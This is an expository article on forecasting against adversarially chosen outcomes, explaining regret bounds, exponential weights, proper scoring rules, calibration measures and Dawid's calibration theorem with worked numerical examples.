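# Regret and calibration: two benchmarks for forecasters facing adversarial outcomes

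## Forecasting when an adversary chooses the outcomes

Sequential probability forecasting means repeatedly stating how likely an event is, then finding out soon afterward whether it happens. Weather services do this when they announce tomorrow's chance of rain each day, as do bookmakers and prediction markets. Classical statistics usually treats the outcomes as draws from a stable random source, and a good forecaster is one who learns the source quickly. A newer theory, with roots in statistics, game theory and computer science, does not assume a random source. It models forecasting as a game between a forecaster, who states probabilities, and an adversary, who may choose the outcomes in whatever way hurts the forecaster most.

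Even when an adversary chooses the outcomes, a forecaster can guarantee low regret, which means a total loss nearly as small as that of the best rule in some fixed set. The forecaster can also guarantee calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

### The game, round by round

The game lasts T rounds. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, in *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*, break each round into three moves:

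1. The forecaster settles on a way of choosing a probability. This can be a single number, such as 0.3, or a lottery over several numbers, such as a coin toss between 0.3 and 0.4.
2. The adversary picks the outcome: 1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not.
3. The forecaster runs the lottery, states the number that comes up, and sees the outcome.

Both players remember everything and go on to the next round. The forecaster therefore learns along the way, like a meteorologist who forecasts one day at a time.

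The order of the moves matters a lot. In the usual model, described in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), the adversary sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. It may know the forecaster's method, and even the odds of each possible forecast, but it has to commit to an outcome before the forecast is drawn. An adversary who sees the draw first can win easily. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of an agent who controls the event and reads the forecast first. The agent makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points.

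The outcome can depend on earlier forecasts but not on the current one, so the game does not cover a public forecast of a bank run that itself sets off the run.

### Why assume nothing about the source

Most everyday forecasting assumes that the future will resemble the past. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives the example of a basketball player about to take a free throw, where the natural forecast is the player's success rate so far. That rate can be computed for any sequence of outcomes, but using it to forecast the next throw requires assuming that it still applies, which no statistic of the past throws can confirm.

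The assumption can fail in several ways. The source of the outcomes may change over time. Players age and climates warm, so a model fitted to the last decade describes conditions that no longer hold. Forecasts can also affect later events. If a navigation service predicts a jam on Monday and the road stays clear because drivers avoided it, some of those drivers will ignore the prediction on Tuesday. In other cases, such as poker or fraud detection, the forecaster faces an actual opponent. One could model each of these cases, but the models would rest on assumptions of their own, whereas a guarantee that holds on every possible sequence requires no assumptions about how the outcomes arise.

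The adversary represents the worst case, so using one doesn't require believing that nature is hostile. If a method does acceptably against the most damaging sequence of outcomes, it does acceptably against every sequence, including those that occur naturally. Mathematically, the adversary is a maximum over all sequences, and the forecaster looks for the method whose worst result is as good as possible.

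An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before round 1, so nothing the forecaster does can change it. An adaptive adversary is stronger because it can choose each outcome based on the history so far. The outcome in round 12, for example, can depend on the forecast in round 11. Weather is close to oblivious because forecasts barely affect it, but financial markets can react to forecasts.

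The difference between an oblivious and an adaptive adversary matters only when the forecaster randomises. Without randomness, anyone who knows the method can work out all its forecasts in advance, so an oblivious adversary can prepare the same sequence that an adaptive one would choose. With randomness, an adaptive adversary can react to earlier draws that an oblivious one could not foresee. Theorems differ in which adversary they cover. In the abstract of *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998), Nature picks the data sequence at the start of the game. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a later survey, lets the outcomes depend on earlier forecasts and notes that the same argument still works.

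### Scoring a forecast

A loss function assigns a penalty to a forecast q given the outcome y, which is 0 or 1. The most obvious penalty is the absolute gap |q − y|, and the most common in this literature is the squared gap (q − y)². The average squared gap over all rounds is the Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong in every round scores 1. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters on days that alternate between rain and no rain. The one who forecasts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days has a Brier score of 0, and the one who forecasts 50% every day has a score of 0.25.

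The squared gap has an advantage that the absolute gap lacks. Suppose the event has a true probability of 0.7. With probability 0.7 the outcome is 1 and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 0.3 the outcome is 0 and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = q² − 1.4q + 0.7 = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term vanishes only at q = 0.7, so an honest forecast gives the smallest expected penalty. The remaining 0.21 is the variance of the event, 0.7 × 0.3, which does not depend on q. The absolute gap has expected value 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 1.

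| Stated probability | Expected squared penalty | Expected absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the absolute penalty, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 does best by claiming certainty. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that removes this incentive, because its expected value is smallest when the forecaster states the true probability. The Brier score and the logarithmic loss are both proper. The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

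Against an adversary there may be no true probability for the forecast to match. A proper scoring rule can still be used, because it needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, and a forecaster who privately believes 0.7 still minimises the penalty they expect by saying 0.7. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid was wary of "true" probabilities even for ordinary weather. He doubted that forecasters could agree on which days are similar enough to define one, and preferred to treat a forecast as an estimate of the event itself.

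### Why no guarantee can be absolute

The best imaginable guarantee would be a small total loss on every sequence. No forecaster can offer it.

A forecaster who must guess each binary outcome outright could always pick the value that has been more common so far. This works well on data from a biased coin. But on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, it fails in every round if the forecaster breaks ties in favour of 1, as Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014) point out in *Statistical Learning and Sequential Prediction*. Any forecaster who does not randomise will be wrong in every round on some sequence, because the adversary can work out each guess and play the opposite.

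Randomising helps the forecaster only to a limited extent. If the adversary tosses a fair coin for each outcome, every guess is wrong with probability one half, however the forecaster makes it. For a probability forecast q, the expected squared loss is ½(1 − q)² + ½q² = (q − ½)² + ¼, which is never below ¼. The expected total loss over T rounds, averaged over all 2^T sequences, is therefore at least T/4, so for each forecaster there is at least one sequence on which the expected total loss is T/4 or more.

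A forecaster who ignores the data and always predicts 0.5 has a total squared loss of exactly T/4 on every sequence of T binary outcomes. No forecaster has a smaller worst-case total loss. Rakhlin and Sridharan explain that when the target of the game is total loss, each round can be treated separately, both sides repeat the same best move, and "there is no learning to do".

Rakhlin and Sridharan also state exactly which error rates a guesser can achieve, a result they credit to Thomas Cover. The target share of wrong guesses may differ from sequence to sequence, but it may change by at most 1/T when one of the T outcomes flips. Some randomised guesser meets such a target, in expectation, on every sequence if and only if the target averages at least one half over all sequences. A forecaster can therefore do very well on sequences with some pattern, but only by making more errors on others.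 Rakhlin and Sridharan conclude that forecasters should pick targets that are low on the sequences they expect to meet.

A worthwhile guarantee must therefore be relative to a benchmark. Two natural choices are regret and calibration. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best rule in a fixed set, chosen after the whole sequence is known. When regret is low, even the best of those rules, used throughout, would not have done much better than the forecaster.

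Calibration compares a forecaster's stated probabilities with how often the predicted outcome occurs, without reference to any rival forecaster. Among the rounds with a forecast of 0.3, for example, about 30% should have ended in a 1.

Perdomo and Recht give a small example in which a forecaster's average forecast nearly matches the average outcome even though every forecast is as wrong as possible. The forecaster predicts 0 in the first round and then repeats the previous outcome. The forecasts therefore sum to the total of all the outcomes but the last, so over T rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/T. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if the adversary sees each forecast beforehand. If the adversary always plays the opposite of the forecast, the outcomes run 1, 0, 1, 0 and the forecasts run 0, 1, 0, 1. Calibration is stricter because it compares forecasts with frequencies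 separately for each stated probability. The copying forecaster fails it badly, since the outcome was 1 every time the forecast was 0.

### What "slower than T" means

Regret and calibration guarantees always leave some error, so the rate at which the total error grows with the number of rounds, T, is important. The total is o(T), meaning it grows more slowly than T, if the total divided by T shrinks towards zero as T increases.

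If a forecaster's total error after T rounds is the square root of T, it is 10 after 100 rounds, 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million, so the average error per round falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. A total error of 0.05T averages 5% per round however many rounds there are. For this reason, theorists count a guarantee as meaningful only if total error grows more slowly than T.

This threshold is low, because a total error that grows like T to the power 0.9 also meets it, yet still averages about 25% per round after a million rounds. The exact rate therefore matters to anyone making a finite number of forecasts. The guarantee also covers only the total over the whole run, so a total error of 1,000 in a million rounds could include a thousand consecutive rounds of badly wrong forecasts.

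### Where the two ideas came from

Regret is the older idea. In 1957 James Hannan published strategies for playing a game repeatedly that do nearly as well, on average, as the best single response to the opponent's overall mix of moves. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, blame his cryptic style and notation for the neglect of these results until computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered them in the 1990s. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, had already extended the basic theorem on two-player games to games that pay out in several quantities at once, and later authors applied his theorem to both regret and calibration. Calibration entered the theory through Dawid (1982), who proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must expect to be well calibrated. Oakes (1985)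 showed that no deterministic method can be calibrated whatever happens, and Foster and Vohra then showed that a randomised one can. Their result was published in a journal in 1998, but *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* traces it to a 1991 University of Chicago technical report. As its title indicates, that paper derives calibration directly from Blackwell's theorem.

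## Regret: how a forecaster compares with the best rule in a fixed set

### External, internal and swap regret

Hannan's strategies keep low what theorists now call external regret, which compares performance with that of one fixed alternative. In forecasting, the alternatives are N rules called experts. An expert can be a meteorologist, a computer model or the instruction "always forecast 0.3". In each round the forecaster sees the experts' forecasts before stating a probability, and the same loss function scores the forecaster and the experts.

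If the forecaster's total loss after T rounds is L, and expert i's is Lᵢ, then external regret is

L − min(L₁, …, L_N).

The forecaster doesn't need to know how an expert makes its forecasts. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) allow an expert to be a black box with unknown computing power and private sources of information.

External regret measures the effect of replacing all of the forecasts at once. Internal regret is the largest reduction in loss the forecaster could have achieved by choosing two values, a and b, and saying b on every round where it actually said a. Swap regret is the total reduction from replacing each value with its own best alternative. According to *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* (2020), Foster and Vohra introduced internal regret in 1997, and Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour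 introduced swap regret in 2005.

Suppose a forecaster may say only 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1, and the four experts always say 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 respectively. Over ten rounds, scored by squared loss, the three kinds of regret come out differently:

| Rounds | Forecast | Outcome | Loss | Loss if always 0.4 | Loss if 0 replaces 0.4 | Loss if 0 replaces 0.4 and 1 replaces 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
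| 7–10 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.60 | 2.40 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Regret | | | | external: −0.80 | internal: 0.96 | swap: 1.60 |

The forecaster does better than the best constant forecast, 0.4, so external regret is negative. But the event never happened when the forecast was 0.4 and always happened when it was 0.6, and swap regret measures how much the forecaster lost by not using that pattern.

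Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, since replacing every forecast with the same value is one of the permitted swaps. *On Local Regret* (2012) states that it also lies between internal regret and N times internal regret, where N is the number of options. The factor of N matters when there are many options, because internal regret can then be small even for a player who learns nothing. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) notes that picking uniformly at random gives an internal regret of at most T/N over T rounds, whatever happens. With 1,000 options and 10,000 rounds, that is at most 10.

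### Exponential weights

A simple way to try to keep external regret low is to copy whichever expert has the smallest total loss so far, a rule called follow the leader. Guessing the more common outcome so far is a special case, and it fails on an alternating sequence. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that follow the leader is optimal when the rounds are independent draws from one distribution. Against an adversary, it can lose about half a unit more per round than the best expert.

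A safer forecaster combines the predictions of several experts. If it knew that one expert never errs, it could take a majority vote among the experts that have made no mistakes so far. Each mistake by the majority would eliminate at least half of the remaining experts, so with N experts the forecaster would make at most log₂ N mistakes, or three with ten experts. Without a perfect expert, elimination may remove the expert that turns out best. The weighted majority algorithm, by the computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, instead reduces an expert's weight in the vote after each mistake. If the weight halves each time, the forecaster makes at most about 2.4 × (m + log₂ N) mistakes, where m is the number made by the best expert.

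Exponential weights extends the idea to losses of any size:

1. Every expert starts with weight 1.
2. In each round, the forecaster states the weighted average of the expert forecasts.
3. After the outcome, the forecaster multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that expert's loss in the round. The positive number η is the learning rate, which sets how quickly the forecaster abandons experts that do badly.

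After several rounds an expert's weight is e^(−η × its total loss).

Suppose a forecaster combines two experts, A and B, using squared loss and η = 1. On the first day A gives 0.8 and B gives 0.3, so the forecaster gives 0.55. It rains, so A's loss is 0.04 and B's is 0.49, and their weights become 0.96 and 0.61, or 61% and 39% of the total. If A gives 0.6 and B gives 0.2 the next day, the forecaster gives 0.44, compared with a plain average of 0.40.

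### Why the regret stays small

The proof, as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give it, tracks the sum W of all the weights. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is convex, meaning that the loss of an average of several forecasts is never more than the average of their losses. Squared and absolute loss both meet these conditions.

At the start, W = N. At the end, W is at least the weight of the best expert alone, which is e^(−ηL*) if L* is that expert's total loss. Taking logarithms,

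ln(final W / N) ≥ −ηL* − ln N.

In each round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−ηℓ) over the experts. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding bounds the logarithm of such an average: it is at most −η times the weighted average loss, plus η²/8. By convexity, the forecaster's own loss is no larger than that weighted average. So in each round

change in ln W ≤ −η × (forecaster's loss) + η²/8.

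Adding up all T rounds gives ln(final W / N) ≤ −ηL + η²T/8. Put together, the two inequalities say

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large, because the forecaster takes a long time to find the best expert. A large η inflates the second term, because the forecaster overreacts to single rounds. The two terms balance at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes

L − L* ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

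With N = 10 experts and T = 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.043 and the regret bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. With this learning rate, an expert whose total loss is 100 above the leader's still has 1.4% of the leader's weight. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, reaching 186 for a thousand experts and 263 for a million.

The total weight W is a potential, a single number that summarises all the regrets. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's main contribution was to show that one argument about potentials covers exponential weights, methods that weight experts by powers of their regret, and Blackwell's much older strategy.

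The best learning rate depends on T, which a forecaster may not know. It can guess a short horizon and restart with a longer one each time it reaches the end, but this multiplies the bound by about 3.4. A steadily decreasing learning rate gives a smaller bound. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) reports that with η equal to 2√((ln N)/t) in round t, the regret is at most √(T ln N) at every T. In the example, this bound is 152, compared with 107 when T is known.

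The bound is also lower when the best expert's total loss, L*, is small. If the forecaster knows L* in advance, it can keep the regret below √(2L* ln N) + ln N. For example, if L* is 100 over the 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to about 24.

### Coin flips make order √T unavoidable

No method can improve on this bound for every convex loss. To see why, suppose the loss is absolute and the adversary tosses a fair coin for each outcome. Every forecast then has an expected loss of ½, so the expected total is T/2.

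If each expert also predicts 0 or 1 at random, its total loss averages T/2 with a standard deviation of √T/2, which is 50 over 10,000 rounds. Among ten such experts, the lowest total loss is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below 5,000, so the forecaster's expected regret is about 77. Since this is an average over coin tosses, some particular set of experts and outcomes must produce a regret at least that large.

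For large N and T, the luckiest expert's advantage approaches √((T ln N)/2), which is the bound for exponential weights. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) was the first paper to determine the difference between the forecaster's loss and the best expert's this precisely. Earlier work by Vovk and by Littlestone and Warmuth had shown that the ratio of the two losses could approach 1.

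Worst-case regret grows like √T even when the forecaster competes with only two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. Cover studied this case under absolute loss, where the smallest regret the forecaster can guarantee is about √(T/2π), or about 40 over 10,000 rounds.

### Why squared and logarithmic loss allow less regret

Under squared loss, the coin-tossing experts cannot force regret that grows with the number of rounds T. A forecaster who always says 0.5 loses 1/4 per round, while an expert who guesses 0 or 1 at random loses about 1/2, and no realistic amount of luck closes that gap. To benefit from luck, the experts must stay close to 0.5. Suppose each expert says ½ + d or ½ − d at random. Compared with always saying 0.5, the luckiest of N experts gains about d√(2T ln N) from lucky guesses and loses d²T by moving away from 0.5. The best choice of d leaves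 a net gain of about ½ ln N, which does not depend on T.

Averaging forecasts also helps under squared loss. If two experts forecast 0.2 and 0.8, their average forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens, while the experts' losses average 0.34. Under absolute loss both numbers are 0.5, so averaging gains nothing.

The proof is shortest for the logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability an expert gave to the actual outcome. With η = 1, the update multiplies each weight by p, so an expert's weight is the probability it gave to the whole sequence so far. The forecaster's probability for the sequence is the average of the experts' probabilities, which is at least the largest of them divided by N. Taking logarithms shows that the forecaster's total loss is at most L* + ln N. The method is the same as Bayesian updating from equal prior probabilities, but the guarantee holds even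 if no expert is right about how the outcomes arise. No forecaster can guarantee regret below ln N once T is at least log₂ N.

For squared loss, the same weighted average with η = ½ has regret of at most 2 ln N, because e^(−η(q − y)²) is a concave function of the forecast q when η is at most ½. Concavity removes the η²/8 that the general proof adds in every round, leaving a bound of (ln N)/η.

Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm reduces this by a factor of four. Instead of averaging the forecasts, it computes from the weights how much the forecaster may lose if the outcome is 0 and how much if it is 1, then looks for a forecast that respects both limits. The limits are

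−(1/η) ln(weighted average of e^(−ηℓ)),

with ℓ evaluated at each of the two outcomes. For squared loss on binary events, a suitable forecast always exists for η up to 2, so the regret is at most ½ ln N. The forecast itself is

q = ½ + ¼ ln(A₁/A₀),

where A₁ is the weighted average of e^(−2(1 − f)²) over the expert forecasts f, and A₀ is the weighted average of e^(−2f²). If q falls outside the interval from 0 to 1, the forecaster uses the nearer endpoint. When all the experts agree on f, the formula returns f.

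With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Loss | Method | Bound on regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | exponential weights | √((T ln N)/2) | 107 |
| Squared | exponential weights, η = ½ | 2 ln N | 4.6 |
| Squared | aggregating algorithm, η = 2 | ½ ln N | 1.15 |
| Logarithmic | exponential weights, η = 1 | ln N | 2.3 |

Vovk also worked out which guarantees of the form "at most a times the best expert's loss plus b ln N" are possible for a given loss function. For absolute loss, no guarantee with a = 1 and a fixed b is possible, which is consistent with the coin-flip argument.

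Under squared loss, a forecaster can even compete with infinitely many experts. If the experts are all the constants between 0 and 1, follow the leader forecasts the average of the past outcomes, and its regret after T rounds is at most 8(1 + ln T), or about 82 for 10,000 rounds. The basketball fan who forecasts each free throw from the player's success rate so far therefore does nearly as well as someone who knew the final success rate from the start, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Follow the leader works here because one more outcome barely moves the average. If the only experts were one that always forecasts 0 and one that always forecasts 1, a single outcome could make it switch between them.

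### When the forecaster must randomise

All the averaging methods above are deterministic, and their guarantees hold on every sequence, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Such an adversary can force large losses, but then no expert does much better over the whole run.

Averaging doesn't work when the forecaster can't state an average, for example when it must announce "rain" or "dry" and can't say 60% rain. The adversary can then make any deterministic forecaster wrong in every round. If one expert always says rain and another always says dry, one of them is right in at least half of the T rounds, so the forecaster's regret is at least T/2. Hartline extends the argument to any number of options.

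The forecaster can fix this by picking one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copying its prediction. The expected loss in each round is then the weighted average of the experts' losses, which already appears in the proof. The bound of √((T ln N)/2) therefore holds for the expected regret, even if the loss is not convex.

The regret in a single run also depends on the forecaster's random draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, bad luck in the draws adds at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) to the loss. For T = 10,000 and δ = 5% that is 122, so the regret stays below 230 with probability at least 95%. An adaptive adversary has no advantage here, because the weights depend only on past outcomes and not on which experts the forecaster copied.

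Hannan had reached low regret in a different way, by adding a little random noise to each option's total loss and then choosing the option with the lowest noisy total. Because of the noise, the adversary can't predict which option will lead and target it. Hannan's original bound was N√(3Tm/2) for a game in which the player has N moves and the opponent has m. With N = 10, m = 2 and T = 10,000, that is 1,732. A better choice of noise lowers the bound to the order of √(T ln N), the same as for exponential weights.

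### Lowering internal and swap regret

Low external regret doesn't imply low internal regret, even for exponential weights. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi construct an example with three options, A, B and C, and three equally long periods:

| Period | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Second third | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Last third | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The forecaster mostly follows A through the first two periods and then switches to B. Overall B is the best single option, and the forecaster nearly matches it. In the last period, though, C does better than B in every round. C's weight is so small after its earlier losses that the forecaster never moves to it. The forecaster's regret for playing B instead of C is at least about T/9.

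*Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) defines a forecaster without internal regret as one that, for each option, has no external regret on the rounds where it chose that option. A forecaster can achieve this by running exponential weights with altered copies of its own lottery as the experts. For each ordered pair of distinct options (i, j), one copy moves all the probability of i to j, so N options give N(N − 1) copies. The forecaster then looks for a lottery that equals the weighted average of its own altered copies. Such a lottery always exists and can be found by solving a system of linear equations.

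The forecaster's lottery is the average of its altered copies, so its expected loss is the average of theirs. Its expected internal regret, the amount by which its total expected loss exceeds that of the best copy, is at most √((T ln(N(N − 1)))/2) for N options and T rounds. This is about 150 for ten options and 10,000 rounds. Later sections use this guarantee to build calibrated forecasts.

Multiplying the internal regret bound by N gives a loose bound on swap regret, which is 1,500 in the example. Blum and Mansour found a method whose swap regret is of order √(TN ln N), and *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) describes this rate as optimal. The bound on external regret therefore depends on the number of options N only through a logarithm, while the bound on swap regret grows at a rate close to √N.

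### How the choice of experts sets the strength of the guarantee

A regret bound guarantees a low total loss only if some expert in the set has a low total loss. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, scored by squared loss, a forecaster who always says 0.5 has no regret against constant experts after any even number of rounds, but its total loss after 10,000 rounds is 2,500. If the set also includes an expert that always predicts the opposite of the last outcome, that expert loses at most 1, in the first round. With ten experts in all, the aggregating algorithm then has a total loss of at most about 2.15.

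Experts can also react to context. Suppose the forecaster sorts days into groups, such as "rain yesterday" and "dry yesterday", and considers every rule that assigns one of eleven forecasts (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1) to each group. With two groups there are 121 such rules, and exponential weights has a regret of at most 155 over 10,000 rounds. With ten groups there are almost 26 billion rules, but the bound rises only to 346 because it depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm. The difficulty is computational, since a direct implementation would have to store 26 billion weights.

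A forecaster may also want to keep up when different experts are best at different times. Its regret is then measured against the best schedule for switching between experts. With ten experts and at most five switches in 10,000 rounds, there are about 5 × 10²³ possible schedules, which gives a regret of at most 522, or 0.052 per round. This bound is larger than the 107 for the best single expert, but the best schedule is a much harder target when conditions change partway through.

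Under squared loss, a forecaster can also be compared with every fixed weighted average of the N experts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi bound this regret by 2N ln(eT/2N), which is 144 for the same ten experts, whereas regret against the best single expert is at most 1.15. The larger bound may still be useful, since the best weighted average can be far more accurate than any one expert.

A forecaster can give the experts unequal starting weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. The bound on regret against expert i then depends on that expert's starting weight, πᵢ, instead of on N. Under logarithmic loss the bound is ln(1/πᵢ), which is about 0.7 for an expert that starts with half of the total weight and about 13.8 for one that starts with a millionth. The list of experts can also be infinite, provided the starting weights still add up to 1.

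*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) defines subsequence regret, which measures external regret separately on each of several chosen collections of rounds, such as Mondays or days with a storm warning. Requiring no regret on every collection rules out a forecaster that does well overall but poorly on storm days. Swap regret is the special case in which each collection consists of the rounds where the forecaster took a particular action.

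Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, describe each of these benchmarks as a set of transformations of the player's moves. External regret uses the transformations that replace every move with the same fixed move, and swap regret uses every function from moves to moves. Their framework also covers schedules that vary over time. It includes calibration too, using transformations that select the rounds with forecasts near a given value and compare those forecasts with the outcomes.

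## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies

Calibration depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas regret also depends on which experts the forecaster is compared with. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p it states, the event happens in exactly a fraction p of the rounds where it states p.

Calibration concerns groups of rounds, so it doesn't single out a correct probability for any one round. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that one calibrated forecaster can give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain while another gives it 30%. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because each frequency is an average over a different set of days.

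### Calibration error and calibration score

Forecasts rarely match frequencies exactly, so theorists measure the size of the mismatch. Suppose a forecaster has this record after ten rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

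Grouping the rounds by forecast gives:

| Forecast | Rounds | 1s implied | 1s observed | Gap in number of 1s | Frequency of 1s | Rounds × squared gap in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Total | 10 | 4.8 | 5 | 1.8 | | 0.57 |

The calibration error is the sum of the absolute gaps in the number of 1s, which here is 1.8, or 0.18 per round. Taking absolute values matters because the forecasts of 0.5 were too low and the forecasts of 0.9 were too high. The average forecast, 0.48, is close to the overall frequency of 0.5 only because these errors nearly cancel.

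The calibration score K is the average, over all rounds, of the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency in the rounds with that forecast. Here K = 0.57/10 = 0.057. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the forecasts of 0.9 contribute more to K than the forecasts of 0.5, although they contribute less to the calibration error.

K is never larger than the average calibration error and never smaller than its square (Foster and Hart 2022, *Calibeating*), so the two measures approach zero together. In the example, the average calibration error is 0.18 and its square is 0.032, and K is 0.057, which lies between them.

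### Why tiny changes in the forecasts matter

Both measures put forecasts of 0.5 and 0.501 in separate groups. If the forecaster in the example had added a different tiny amount to each of its ten forecasts, each round would form its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. The calibration error would rise from 1.8 to about 4.5, even though the forecasts would barely change.

*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) gives a more extreme case. If half of the outcomes are 1 and the forecaster always says 0.5, the calibration error is zero. If each forecast differs from 0.5 by a different tiny amount, the error over T rounds is about T/2, or 500 over 1,000 rounds. This is also a practical problem because a neural network may give a slightly different probability for every case it sees.

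Calibration is usually checked by binning, which means grouping nearby forecasts before comparing them with observed frequencies. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes how the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight published its record this way. The site's 10% bin held 107,962 forecasts, and the events in it happened 9% of the time.

Even with binning, the measured calibration error can jump when a forecast crosses the edge of a bin. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally likely cases. In one, the forecast is just below 0.5 and the event never happens. In the other, the forecast is just above 0.5 and the event always happens. With an odd number of equally wide bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the average error is 0. With an even number, a bin edge at 0.5 separates them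 and the average error is about 0.5.

Wide bins can hide real errors because forecasts that are too high cancel forecasts that are too low. Narrow bins hold few forecasts each, so chance can make well-calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) analyses this trade-off. Suppose 1,000 events are fair coin tosses and all the forecasts are extremely close to 0.5. With ten bins of 100 forecasts each, the average gap between forecast and frequency is about 0.04. With 100 bins of ten it is about 0.12, and with a separate bin for every forecast it is 0.5.

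Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin edges by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the measured error. Smooth calibration error instead avoids bin edges by giving nearby forecasts similar weights.

### Dawid's theorem: a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

The forecaster in Dawid's 1982 theorem is a Bayesian who starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to all possible sequences of events, and computes each day's forecast from the prior and everything known by then. The forecaster is coherent if these probabilities obey the laws of probability. Otherwise an opponent could offer a set of bets that the forecaster considers fair but is certain to lose money on.

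Dawid tests the forecasts on days picked by a checking rule. The rule may use only what is known before the day's outcome, including the forecast. Otherwise it could pick only the days that turned out dry. Dawid proved that, with probability one under the forecaster's own prior, if the rule picks infinitely many days, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of the event on those days tends to zero.

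Calibration is a special case. If the rule picks the days with a forecast between 0.29 and 0.31, the forecaster is certain that the frequency of rain on those days will eventually settle in or very near that range. The same certainty holds for every other such range and every other permitted rule. Dawid later proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) that any two sequences of forecasts that both pass a test of this kind must agree in the long run.

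The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. Each day's error is the outcome minus the forecast. The forecast is the forecaster's expected value for the outcome given everything known so far, so the expected error is zero whatever has happened before. The running total of the errors is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings from fair bets. Picking days with a checking rule is like choosing when to bet, which cannot make a fair game profitable.

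The variance of each error is at most 1/4, and errors on different days are uncorrelated, so their variances add. After n selected days, the standard deviation of the average error is at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000.

This makes a large gap unlikely at any given time, but Dawid had to show that the gap eventually disappears for good. He divided the error on the nth selected day by n. The variances of these smaller errors add up to at most

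¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41,

however long the forecasting continues. A martingale with bounded variance settles at a finite limit, and a standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors tends to zero.

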